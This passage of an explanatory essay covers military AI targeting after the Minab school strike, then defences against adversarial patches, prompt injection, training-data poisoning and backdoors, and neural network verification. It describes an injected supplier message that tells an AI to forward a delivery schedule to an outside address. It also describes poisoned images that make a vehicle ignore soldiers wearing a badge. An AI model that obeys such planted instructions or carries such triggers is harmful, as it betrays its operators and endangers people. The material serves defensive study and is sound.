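Stanley treats the speed as proof that the system works, but it shows only that the military can strike many targets quickly, not that the targets were correct. To judge that, the public would need to know how many recommendations reviewers rejected and how many approved ones turned out to be wrong. Congress does not seem to have these figures either. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that even the leaders of the responsible committee did not know how the military was using AI in the campaign.

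### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Erfan reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian officials put the death toll at 175 or more.

The building had once been part of a neighbouring military compound. Walls separated the two by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the database planners used for targeting (Los Angeles Times, cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*).

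A preliminary Pentagon inquiry in March found the United States at fault. According to The New York Times (2026), officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data. Officials thought the mistake was probably an ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

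If press accounts are right, the full inquiry gives AI a larger role. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials familiar with the findings told Bloomberg of a chain of failures that included old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Staff cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody with that job reviewed the site. These are anonymous accounts of an unpublished document. Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026).

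Neither version says that an AI system mistook a school for a base. The false record was years older than the campaign, and a human planner without AI would have found the same entry. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike, is therefore overstated. The more plausible criticism is that the pace of the campaign took away time someone might have used to check a recent photograph.

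Some staff at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and it did not. If so, this was an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not test. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program from the one those staff relied on. The difference matters for the remedy, because a new alert would help people who had none but would do little for people who were already dismissing alerts.

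### The September hearing and the case for approval

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, and critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was apparently the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission's five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon, the only body that could have said how long its reviewers take.

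Supporters of human approval most often argue that it provides accountability, and not all of them claim that it catches many errors. LASR says that someone must be responsible if an AI makes a wrong decision. A court can punish an officer, and an officer who knows this has a reason to be careful. Pentagon officials likewise stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike.

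An approver may also have information that the system lacks, such as news from ten minutes ago that a ceasefire has begun or that the convoy on the screen belongs to an ally. Approving an attack involves a legal judgement too, because the law of war forbids one if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A network that labels a building "barracks" with a score of 0.97 has not estimated the harm or the advantage, and the advantage depends on what the commander is trying to achieve.

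The legal argument seems the strongest of these, because it would still apply if the AI never misidentified anything. But it requires an approver who has time to do the weighing. The accountability argument has a similar weakness, because an officer who had a minute and a false database entry is a poor candidate to hold responsible for Minab. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone". A human signature also doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held to account. Three sources told CNN that Central Command's leaders had the findings for months without ordering the intelligence review that normally follows (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

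There are good reasons to keep a person in the decision even if that person catches few mistakes. But a developer should not assume the person will catch, say, 90 percent of errors unless someone has measured how many they catch.

### Making approval work better

One well-supported improvement is to make approvers judge for themselves before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. Participants relied less on wrong advice under these designs than when they were simply shown the AI's answer and an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a military that chooses software based on user ratings may well buy a less effective design.

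To judge a recommendation independently, an analyst also needs evidence that is independent of the AI's. Reading the Minab database entry before the AI's recommendation would not have exposed the error, because the two agreed. An analyst who had to classify the building from a recent image, with the old label hidden, would probably have seen the playground.

According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), a bill that three House members introduced in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The Defense Intelligence Agency's database is a non-AI source, so the Minab strike could have met this requirement as Axios describes it. A rule requiring a second source that is recent and not derived from the first would be more useful. The bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop",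 and "oversight" could mean only that someone watches.

Managers could also plant errors among the AI's recommendations. Airport security software uses a similar method, inserting the image of a gun into the X-ray of a harmless bag and then telling the screener whether they caught it. This addresses people's tendency to miss a larger share of the things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

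Planting errors would also measure the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, a figure missing from the whole debate. If 2 percent of 1,000 daily recommendations were planted errors, reviewers would face 20 a day. If they caught 60 in a row, the $3/p$ rule would give 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than one in twenty errors of that kind. The planted errors would have to include sites where a newer image contradicts an outdated label, as well as obvious blunders. The software would also have to reliably remove each false target before it could reach a weapon, and a fault in that mechanism could kill people.

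A workload cap would protect the time these steps take. Suppose a careful check takes one person 30 minutes, and a reviewer can do six hours of checking in a shift. Each reviewer can then check 12 targets a day, so checking 1,000 targets in a day takes 84 reviewers, or 167 if two people check each target separately. Both numbers are small compared with the 2,000 people in the targeting cell of 2003. If reviewers were scarce, the cap would force commanders to strike fewer targets a day or start checking earlier. They could have started earlier at Minab, since the site had been on a target list for years, as Senator Tim Kaine pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. Kaine (2026) also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and what happens to the target afterwards. Without such procedures, the authority to refuse a target has little practical effect.

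Central Command has so far relied more on software. Since the strike, it and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more open-source information and tightened the review of planned targets before a strike. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

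These changes are aimed at the right problem, but Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many stale records the new checks find or how often they raise false alarms. If CNN's sources are right about the earlier alerts, the more important figure is how many of the new alerts reviewers act on when a target arrives every 86 seconds.

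## Defences against deceptive inputs and tampered training data

The database record behind the Minab strike was wrong because nobody had updated it. An enemy can also give an AI system false information on purpose, for example by putting a printed pattern on a vehicle, hiding instructions in a document that a language model will read, or tampering with training data months before anyone uses the system. These attacks are harder to guard against than fog or old maps, because the attacker searches for inputs that the model gets wrong and searches again after each fix.

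### How an adversarial example works

Training adjusts a network's parameters to make its loss small. To create an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ the correct answer, $\delta$ the change to each brightness value and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed to any one value. Researchers often set $\varepsilon$ to 4 or 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and people hardly notice changes that small.

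Such faint changes can have a large effect because an image contains so many values. A very simple model might multiply each of 150,000 brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by either 0.001 or −0.001, add up the results, and report a person if the total is above zero. Shifting each value by 4/255 in a random direction typically moves the total by only about 0.006, because the shifts mostly cancel. Shifting each value by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the total reduces it by about 2.4, nearly 400 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) that they behave enough like this model for small shifts to add up in the same way.

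An attacker usually can't edit a vehicle's camera images, but can change the scene in front of the camera. A printed patch covers only a small part of the image, but the attacker can change the colours in that part by any amount. The patch has to work from many distances and angles, in sun and in shade, and with the colours a printer can produce. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied patches on car roofs that stop a detector from finding the car in aerial images. The attacker doesn't need access to that detector, because a patch designed against a similar, openly available model may also work on it.

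An adversarial patch can hide a vehicle from a neural network and still be conspicuous to a person, so a human who looks at the same image may catch the attack.

### What the main defences cost

The most studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on the most damaging version of each image they can find:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

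In adversarial training, the inner maximisation finds the attack and the outer minimisation trains the network on the attacked images in the ordinary way. Finding the attack takes several extra passes through the network for every image, so training becomes much slower. The network also becomes less accurate on ordinary images. Wang and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 20 percent in classifiers, and one detector whose standard score fell by 36 percent. The protection mainly covers the kind of change used in training, so a network that resists faint changes across a whole image may still miss a car with a patch on it.

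Wang and colleagues tried a less demanding method for developers with fewer than 1,000 labelled images. They first trained a car detector normally. They then blacked out everything except the cars and put patches of random pixels on them, so that the detector had to recognise a partly covered car without help from the background. Finally, they mixed the original images back in, because otherwise the detector might learn that anything not black is a car. Its average confidence on ordinary images stayed above 0.90, and under attack it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. Tests with printed patches also showed a gain. However, higher confidence doesn't always mean that more cars are found. If the detector reports a car only when its confidence is above 0.5, it will still miss a car when confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

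Input filters are meant to remove an attack from an image before it reaches the network, for instance by compressing or smoothing the image. Filtering can also remove real detail, which matters if a distant soldier is only 20 pixels tall. Wang and colleagues note that attackers who knew about compression filters have defeated them, and that physical patches are smooth enough to survive compression. Other filters find the patch and blank it out, but they may also blank out a real object.

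Detection rejects images that look suspicious and leaves the rest unchanged. The network's accuracy on accepted images doesn't suffer, but each false alarm leaves the system without an answer, and a 5 percent false alarm rate would interrupt the supply vehicle every two seconds. Detectors can also be fooled. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and evaded all ten, essentially by searching for images that fooled the classifier and the detector together.

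Sensor fusion, which combines different types of sensor, can force an attacker to deceive more than one. How much this helps depends on the combining rule and the attacker's goal. Suppose the supply vehicle brakes if either its camera network or its laser rangefinder reports an obstacle. An enemy who wants it to hit someone must defeat both, but one who wants to strand it on an exposed road needs to trigger only one. If the vehicle brakes only when both report an obstacle, defeating one is enough to cause a collision, but stranding the vehicle requires triggering both. The first rule causes needless stops in ordinary use, but it is clearly better for a vehicle near pedestrians because the second is more likely to miss people.

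### Accuracy under attack

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each one with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image datasets. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 on the two CIFAR datasets and by up to 4 out of 255 on ImageNet.

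| Image collection | Most robust model, no attack | Same model under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

An ordinary network's accuracy is typically close to zero under these attacks, so adversarial training clearly helps. But the resulting models still make far more errors than a safety engineer would accept. On ImageNet, the most robust model misclassifies more than a third of attacked images, and it misclassifies more than twice as many unaltered images as the best ordinary model.

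The comparison in the last column is a little unfair, because some of the best ordinary models were trained on far more data. The robust ImageNet models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary models of the same architecture. In July 2026 the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so progress may have slowed, or researchers may have moved on to other problems.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a fraction $q$ of images are attacked and the best ordinary ImageNet model gets all of those wrong. The two models make equally many errors when

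$$0.212(1-q)+0.379q=0.090(1-q)+q$$

which gives $q\approx0.16$. By this count, the robust model is the better choice only if the enemy alters at least one image in six. A quiet base should prefer the ordinary model, and the same base under attack might prefer the robust one. This is a practical example of Berzins' complaint that risk analysts treat the probability of hostile action as constant. The calculation does count all errors equally, though, and an enemy will choose the errors that do most harm. One hidden soldier matters more than a hundred mislabelled bushes.

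### Why defences fail against attackers who adapt

In 2021 the naval team concluded that no defence in the literature was viable against adversarial examples. Berzins noted that one public software library contained fifty methods for generating them, and that new methods appeared regularly. The team's own defence outperformed all previously known defences, but Berzins still listed how to mitigate the risk as an open question.

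Published success rates for defences against deceptive inputs may be overstated. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences, and all were much weaker than reported. Most of their developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attack around it. The researchers read each defence's paper for possible weaknesses, studied the code, built an attack for that particular defence, and revised the attack when it failed.

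A defence often passes its developers' tests because it disrupts the attack algorithm without making the network more reliable. Many attacks repeatedly adjust an input in the direction that increases the loss, a measure of the network's error. If a defence makes the loss look flat near the original input, the algorithm stops and the defence passes the test. Inputs that fool the network still exist, and an attacker can find them using a smoother approximation of the network. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, therefore gives very little weight to tests against attackers who do not adapt to the defence.

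Developers also have an incentive to stop looking for weaknesses in their own defences. A team that has spent a year on a defence may publish it after a few standard attacks fail, but an enemy will keep trying for as long as the target is worth the effort.

Adversarial training has held up better than most alternatives. Stronger attacks tend to lower the measured accuracy of adversarially trained models without reducing it to zero. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, one ImageNet model classified 48.4 percent of images correctly under a single common attack and 42.4 percent under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so the benchmark figures are best read as upper limits on accuracy under attack. The next section covers methods that prove a lower limit, such as bound propagation and randomised smoothing.

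On this evidence, the naval team's conclusion still holds wherever the network's output alone determines whether someone gets hurt. It is too harsh if a "viable" defence only has to make attacks noticeably harder.

### What US defence programmes have found

When DARPA set up its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme, attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target and were getting better at beating countermeasures, according to DARPA's *GARD*. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the agency handed the resulting defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in March 2024.

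The programme's test tools may be more useful than any one defence. DOT&E lists a virtual testbed for repeatable evaluations, a library of attacks and defences, a collection for research on physical patches, and "test dummies", deliberately typical defences for researchers to practise on. The tools are meant to fix the weak testing that failed to expose so many bad defences.

It is much less clear how well these attacks work in war. DARPA's *SABER*, the page for a newer programme, says that researchers usually test attacks in simulation or in carefully controlled surroundings, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. The agency calls the resulting risk to battlefield systems "largely unknown". Mud, motion and bad light might defeat many adversarial patches, but the lack of operational evidence is also a reason not to assume that fielded systems would survive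 a competent attack.

DARPA's SABER programme is meant to replace guesswork with tests by a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for nine months of exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, whose uses include resupply, followed by a similar round against drones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team must consider effects on several sensors, because the test vehicles have cameras and lidar and the drones have ordinary and thermal cameras. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also target the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

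*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems under DARPA's SABER programme. DARPA does not seem to have published any results yet.

### Prompt injection

Language models have a similar weakness. Suppose a staff officer asks an AI assistant to summarise 50 messages from suppliers, and one message tells any AI that reads it to forward the delivery schedule to an outside address. The model receives the officer's request and the messages as one stream of text, so it may follow that instruction as if the officer had written it. This attack is called prompt injection, and it does the most harm when the model is an agent that can send messages, change files or issue orders.

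As with altered images, the attacker controls part of the input and looks for a version that produces the wrong output. But the attacker has more freedom because there is no equivalent of the limit $\varepsilon$. The hidden instruction can be any text in any language, so developers can't define the set of inputs to train against.

The usual defences resemble those for images. Developers train the model to ignore instructions in documents, add a filter that looks for suspicious text, or mark where the untrusted text begins and ends. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting a model to break its safety rules. Most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, much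 as happened with image defences five years earlier.

Training does make models more resistant. In November 2025 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 against a collection of strong attacks. Attackers succeeded about 5 percent of the time with one attempt, about 34 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance, at least one in a hundred would almost always succeed, so some targets must have been much harder than others. Newer models have probably improved on this, but a 5 percent success rate per attempt is still a poor defence if the attacker can send a hundred messages for free.

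A more promising approach is to limit what the model can do if it is fooled. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues use one model to write a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools, and conventional software checks where each piece of data came from before allowing an action. In the example, the software would stop the schedule from going to an address that came from a supplier's message. The system completed 77 percent of a set of test tasks, while an undefended system completed 84 percent.

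That is a modest sacrifice for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The approach follows the same logic as runtime assurance, and it works only where someone can write down which actions are allowed. It also can't stop a hidden instruction from corrupting the summary itself, for instance by making the model leave out a warning about a bridge. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advised developers to limit the damage instead.

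### How a little poisoned data plants a fault

An attacker who can alter the training data can create a weakness in the network instead of searching for one. To make the supply vehicle ignore soldiers with a particular badge, someone could add 100 pictures of them, with no boxes drawn around them, to its 100,000 training images. These pictures carry only about 0.1 percent of the weight in the average loss, but no other picture contradicts them, so the network can learn to ignore anyone with the badge without getting worse at anything else. Held-out tests won't reveal the fault unless somebody in the test images wears the badge.

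A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted fault that a particular input, called the trigger, activates. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted one in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for each model, although the largest had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor was harmless, since its trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler one might take more poisoned documents. Even so, if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, a supplier's claim that 99.99 percent of its data are clean gives little assurance.

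IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme for several years on finding trojans in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast but much less effective on large models, where the traces of a trojan become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that activates the trojan. It takes far more computation and was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests.

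The detectors often failed on models unlike those their developers had practised on. One team's detectors did well on the August 2020 image classifiers they were built for, but generalised only a little to the December set and poorly to the February 2021 set. The team's later detectors coped with a wider range, so the earlier failures were partly due to inexperience. But a method that worked for images needed a lot of rework to handle text, and Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models.

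The search also found faults that nobody had planted. A network trained on images in which cows nearly always stand on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like any other trigger. Whether a fault was deliberate hardly matters to a safety engineer, so a trojan detector could be worth running even on a model from a trusted supplier.

Removing a trojan is harder than finding it. The programme scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack's success that a repair removed by the share of ordinary accuracy that remained:

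$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of attempts in which the trigger works. If a repair cuts $A$ from 95 to 5 percent but also lowers accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, the fidelity is 0.85. Even at that score, the badge hides a soldier one time in twenty, and the vehicle makes nearly twice as many ordinary errors as before. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

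### What records, filters and access control achieve

It is usually better to keep bad data out. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) recommends records of where data came from, limits on who can reach them, integrity checks on models, audits, and a list of each system's software components. Each measure blocks some routes and leaves others open:

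| Measure | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and digital fingerprints | Changes made after someone recorded the file | Data that were already bad when they arrived |
| Access control and audit logs | Outsiders, and staff with no reason to touch the data | An authorised insider; a compromised supplier |
| Filtering and relabelling | Wrong labels and odd-looking items | Altered images that look normal and have correct labels |
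| List of software components | Slow searches for affected systems once a component is known to be bad | A bad component that nobody has discovered |

Fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, are particularly worthwhile for data from the web. Large image collections often consist of links, and the pictures behind the links can change after the curators have checked them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) estimated that an attacker could have altered 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million (0.01 percent) for about $60. Checking each picture against a fingerprint of the original would reveal the change, although it would also reject pictures that somebody had innocently resized.

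If a share $p$ of the images is poisoned, inspectors need to relabel about $3/p$ random images by hand for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That is about 3,000 images if one in 1,000 is poisoned, and about 300,000 if one in 100,000 is. Finding one poisoned image is very useful because inspectors can then look for more with the same badge, but a careful attacker can make the search laborious.

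There is no good evidence of how much any of these measures reduces risk. The department's guide applies the military's general Risk Management Framework for cybersecurity to AI, and Kroll and Berzins observed in 2022 that such frameworks are not known to improve outcomes. The guide also lets defence organisations choose which recommendations suit them. Its advice is still sensible, because fingerprints and access limits require few resources and unprotected data is easy to attack.

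The measures are weakest where the military buys a finished model. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that general-purpose commercial models expose military systems to new supply-chain attacks, partly because nothing separates the commercial versions from the military ones. They quote the Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. A buyer can check that a delivered model is the one the company shipped, but not what was in the billions of web pages it was trained on. The Pentagon's plan to deploy new models within 30 days of release leaves little time even for the checks that are possible. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including checks on a model's origin, filters during use and continuous monitoring,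 because no single safeguard is sufficient.

### Making attacks expensive

Spammers adapt to each new filter, so the solution is often to make spam unprofitable, as Kroll and Berzins point out. They think similar solutions probably exist for attacks on AI, but that researchers rarely study them.

An attack is worthwhile for the enemy roughly when

$$sV>C$$

where $s$ is the chance that it succeeds, $V$ its value to the enemy and $C$ its cost. Most research on adversarial examples tries to reduce $s$ by improving the network. The rest of the system offers other options. A speed limit and a rangefinder reduce $V$, because fooling the camera no longer makes the supply vehicle run someone over. Keeping the model secret and limiting how often outsiders can query it raises $C$, since Kroll and Berzins warn that attackers can extract knowledge of a model by querying it and use that to build adversarial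 examples. Soldiers who report strange patterns on walls raise it further.

An enemy who wants to stop one vehicle can already dig a ditch or lay a mine, so a patch that costs more than a mine adds little threat. The danger is greater when many vehicles share a model. If a patch costs $50,000 to design and $20 to print, using it against one vehicle costs $50,020, but using it against 1,000 costs $70 per vehicle. Fielding several different models would raise the attacker's costs, but only to a limited extent, because models tend to share errors and a patch made for one often works on another. Building them all on the same public model would remove most of the benefit.

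Frequent retraining might also make an old patch useless, but the army would then have to repeat much of its safety testing each time. Changing the parts around the model, such as where the vehicle drives and which sensor can stop it, avoids this drawback if engineers have already verified the alternatives. The comparison with spam is limited because a spammer gives up when the profits disappear, but a state at war may be willing to spend millions to sink one ship.

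## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

Attack tests such as AutoAttack show only that particular attacks failed. A mathematical proof can cover every attack up to a given size, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It has the form

$$\text{for every } x\in X:\quad f_\theta(x)\in Y$$

$X$ is a set of inputs that engineers specify, $f_\theta$ is the trained network and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. For the supply vehicle, $X$ might be a photograph of a soldier and every version of it in which no brightness value differs from the original by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. $Y$ would be the outputs that report a person.

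Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed formula, even if nobody understands why it works. There are two main ways to find them.

### Solvers that search for a counterexample

A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. An example is

$$y=\max(0,\,2a-b)$$

where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose engineers want to prove that $y$ is always at least 0.4. They give the neuron to a solver, a program that looks for numbers that satisfy a list of constraints, and ask for values of $a$ and $b$ that make $y$ less than 0.4.

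The solver considers two cases. In the first, $2a-b$ is negative and $y$ is zero. This cannot occur, because $2a$ is at least 0.8 and $b$ is at most 0.3. In the second, $y$ equals $2a-b$, so it is at least 0.5. Neither case gives a counterexample, so the claim is true. If the engineers had claimed that $y$ is always below 1, the solver would have returned $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$ as a counterexample, because they give $y=1.1$.

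An exact method like this always ends with a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. But each neuron doubles the number of possible cases, so a network with 300 neurons has about $10^{90}$. Solvers can rule out most cases in bulk, but no known method is fast on every network because the problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

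### Pushing ranges through the layers

Approximate methods calculate a range for each neuron's output and pass it to the next layer. For the neuron above, the lowest output is $2\times0.4-0.3=0.5$ and the highest is $2\times0.6-0.1=1.1$. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, so it is feasible for large networks.

The ranges grow too wide because the program doesn't track how the neurons are related. Suppose a second neuron computes $\max(0,\,2a+b)$, which ranges from 0.9 to 1.5, and the next layer subtracts the first neuron from the second. The true result is $2b$, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. A program that uses only the two neurons' ranges must pair the lowest value of each with the highest value of the other, so it gets −0.2 to 1.0. That range is three times too wide, and the program can't use it to prove that the result is positive. If every layer tripled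 the width in this way, the range would be 729 times too wide after six layers.

A range that is too wide can prevent the proof of a true property, but it cannot lead to the proof of a false one. Better programs keep formulas as well as ranges. In the example, they would keep $2a+b$ and $2a-b$, so the $2a$ would cancel. If a neuron's total could be positive or negative, they enclose its output between two straight lines, which widens the range somewhat. When the final range is still too wide, they split the problem into smaller cases and try again.

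The best tools now combine these formulas with splitting and run on graphics processors, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). With enough splitting, an approximate method can become exact.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so if nearly all the copies gave the same answer before the change, most of them still will.

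Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. No change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the average below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared brightness differences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

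The guarantee is statistical because the program estimates $p$ from a sample. If all of 1,000 copies give "person", $p$ is at least 0.997 with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three. With noise of 0.25, $R$ is then 0.69, and using 100,000 copies raises it only to about 1.0. The vehicle would also have to classify many copies of each image while operating, because the guarantee applies to the majority answer, not the network's answer on the original image. At ten images a second, 1,000 copies of each means running the network 10,000 times a second.

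*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) guaranteed correct answers on 49 percent of ImageNet test images against changes smaller than 0.5, measured as Euclidean distance with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in an image, shifts each value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255. A printed patch of 20 by 20 pixels that shifts each value it covers by half the full range produces a change of about 17, so the guarantee does not cover it.

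### The ACAS Xu networks

Work on these proofs began with ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes, but then had to show that the networks never gave dangerous advice.

Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked them with a solver. One property is that the network must not advise that the way is clear if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

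The solver proved many properties and found counterexamples to others. Most of the counterexamples broke a rule that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A network that breaks this rule advises an unnecessary turn, which is a nuisance but seldom dangerous, so the number of counterexamples is a poor measure of how unsafe the networks were.

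According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original checks of the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 within the limit, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. Kroll and Berzins called ACAS Xu small by modern standards but rich enough to represent a real problem, which still seems fair.

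### What the best tools can prove

The annual competition runs every tool on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. Each tool normally has six hours in total for each set of problems. The table shows the results of the 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, on some of the sets that Kaulen and colleagues report.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
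|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Small images, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small images, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

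The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled every problem about the largest network, partly because some of them allowed only one pixel to change and the time limit averaged about 20 minutes per problem. It failed on more than a third of the problems about the tiny transformers, where the time limit was 100 seconds. The designers had also removed the easy problems from the three sets of small images, so the failure rate on ordinary problems would be lower.

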